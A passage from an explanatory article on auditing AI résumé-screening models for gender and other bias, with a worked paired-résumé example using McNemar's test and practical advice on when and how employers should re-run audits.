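| Human review | Mistakes that a reviewer has the time and information to notice | Deference to the model, and applicants nobody reads about | Employers with enough staff |

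Anonymisation is the best starting point for most employers because it is cheap and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. None of the experiments on these remedies measured bias by age or disability. Removing Reed's graduation year might reduce age bias, but a long work history would still suggest that she is older. With any of these remedies, a model might still mark her down for a career break.

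### A small audit for an employer

An employer can check whether a remedy works by running a paired-résumé audit on its own system. Suppose the employer makes two versions of each of 1,000 résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The model makes the same decision on both versions in 940 pairs. It advances only the man's version in 40 pairs and only the woman's in 20. The callback gap is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 percentage points in favour of men.

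McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce this result. If the names made no difference, each of the 60 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 30 should favour each side. With *b* pairs favouring men and *c* favouring women, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-1)^2}{60} \approx 6.0$$

Subtracting 1 corrects for using whole-number counts, and without it the statistic would be 6.7. A value of 6.0 gives a p-value of about 0.01, so if the names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen in about 1 in 100 audits.

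The 940 pairs with equal outcomes give no information about the direction of any bias, because a model that advances or rejects both Danielle and Daniel favours neither. These pairs do affect the size of the gap. Adding 9,000 more would leave the test statistic at 6.0 but shrink the gap to 0.2 points. The employer should report the gap and its margin of error as well as the p-value. For the original 1,000 pairs, the 95% range is about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

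A model can be biased even if an audit finds no statistically significant gap. If the true gap were 1 point and about 60 pairs still split, an audit of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Testing for many kinds of bias makes false positives more likely. If an employer runs ten independent tests on an unbiased model, there is a 40% chance that at least one will find a significant gap at the usual 5% threshold.

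The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs of names on each of 100 résumés would make 1,000 pairs, but they would be less informative than pairs from 1,000 different résumés. Keita and colleagues therefore averaged the results for each résumé before testing them. They also checked automatically that the versions differed only where intended. Running some identical résumés twice helps too, because a model that often gives different answers to the same résumé will produce split pairs even when the name has no effect.

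An audit should use the employer's actual prompt, including any text about the company or how selective to be. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on the audit of Texas teaching applicants, also advises testing the model the way it will be used. It says the impact ratios in that audit were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. An employer should use many names for each group, cover the kinds of jobs it fills, and include many borderline résumés. If the model compares applicants, the audit should present each pair in both orders.

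Separate tests should vary age, disability, career breaks, and clues such as languages and colleges. These tests are essential when the software deletes names, because a test that only changes Danielle to Daniel then gives the model two identical résumés. That test will find no consistent bias even if the model responds strongly to other clues.

The employer should repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the model or anyone changes the prompt, the anonymisation software, the type of job or the share of applicants to advance. Karvonen and Marks produced large gaps just by adding a company description, so even a small edit to the prompt is a reason to test again. Vendors may change a model without telling customers, so regular audits, perhaps every three months, are also sensible. Reusing the same résumés makes it easier to see what changed, and adding new ones guards against a remedy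 that works only on the old set.
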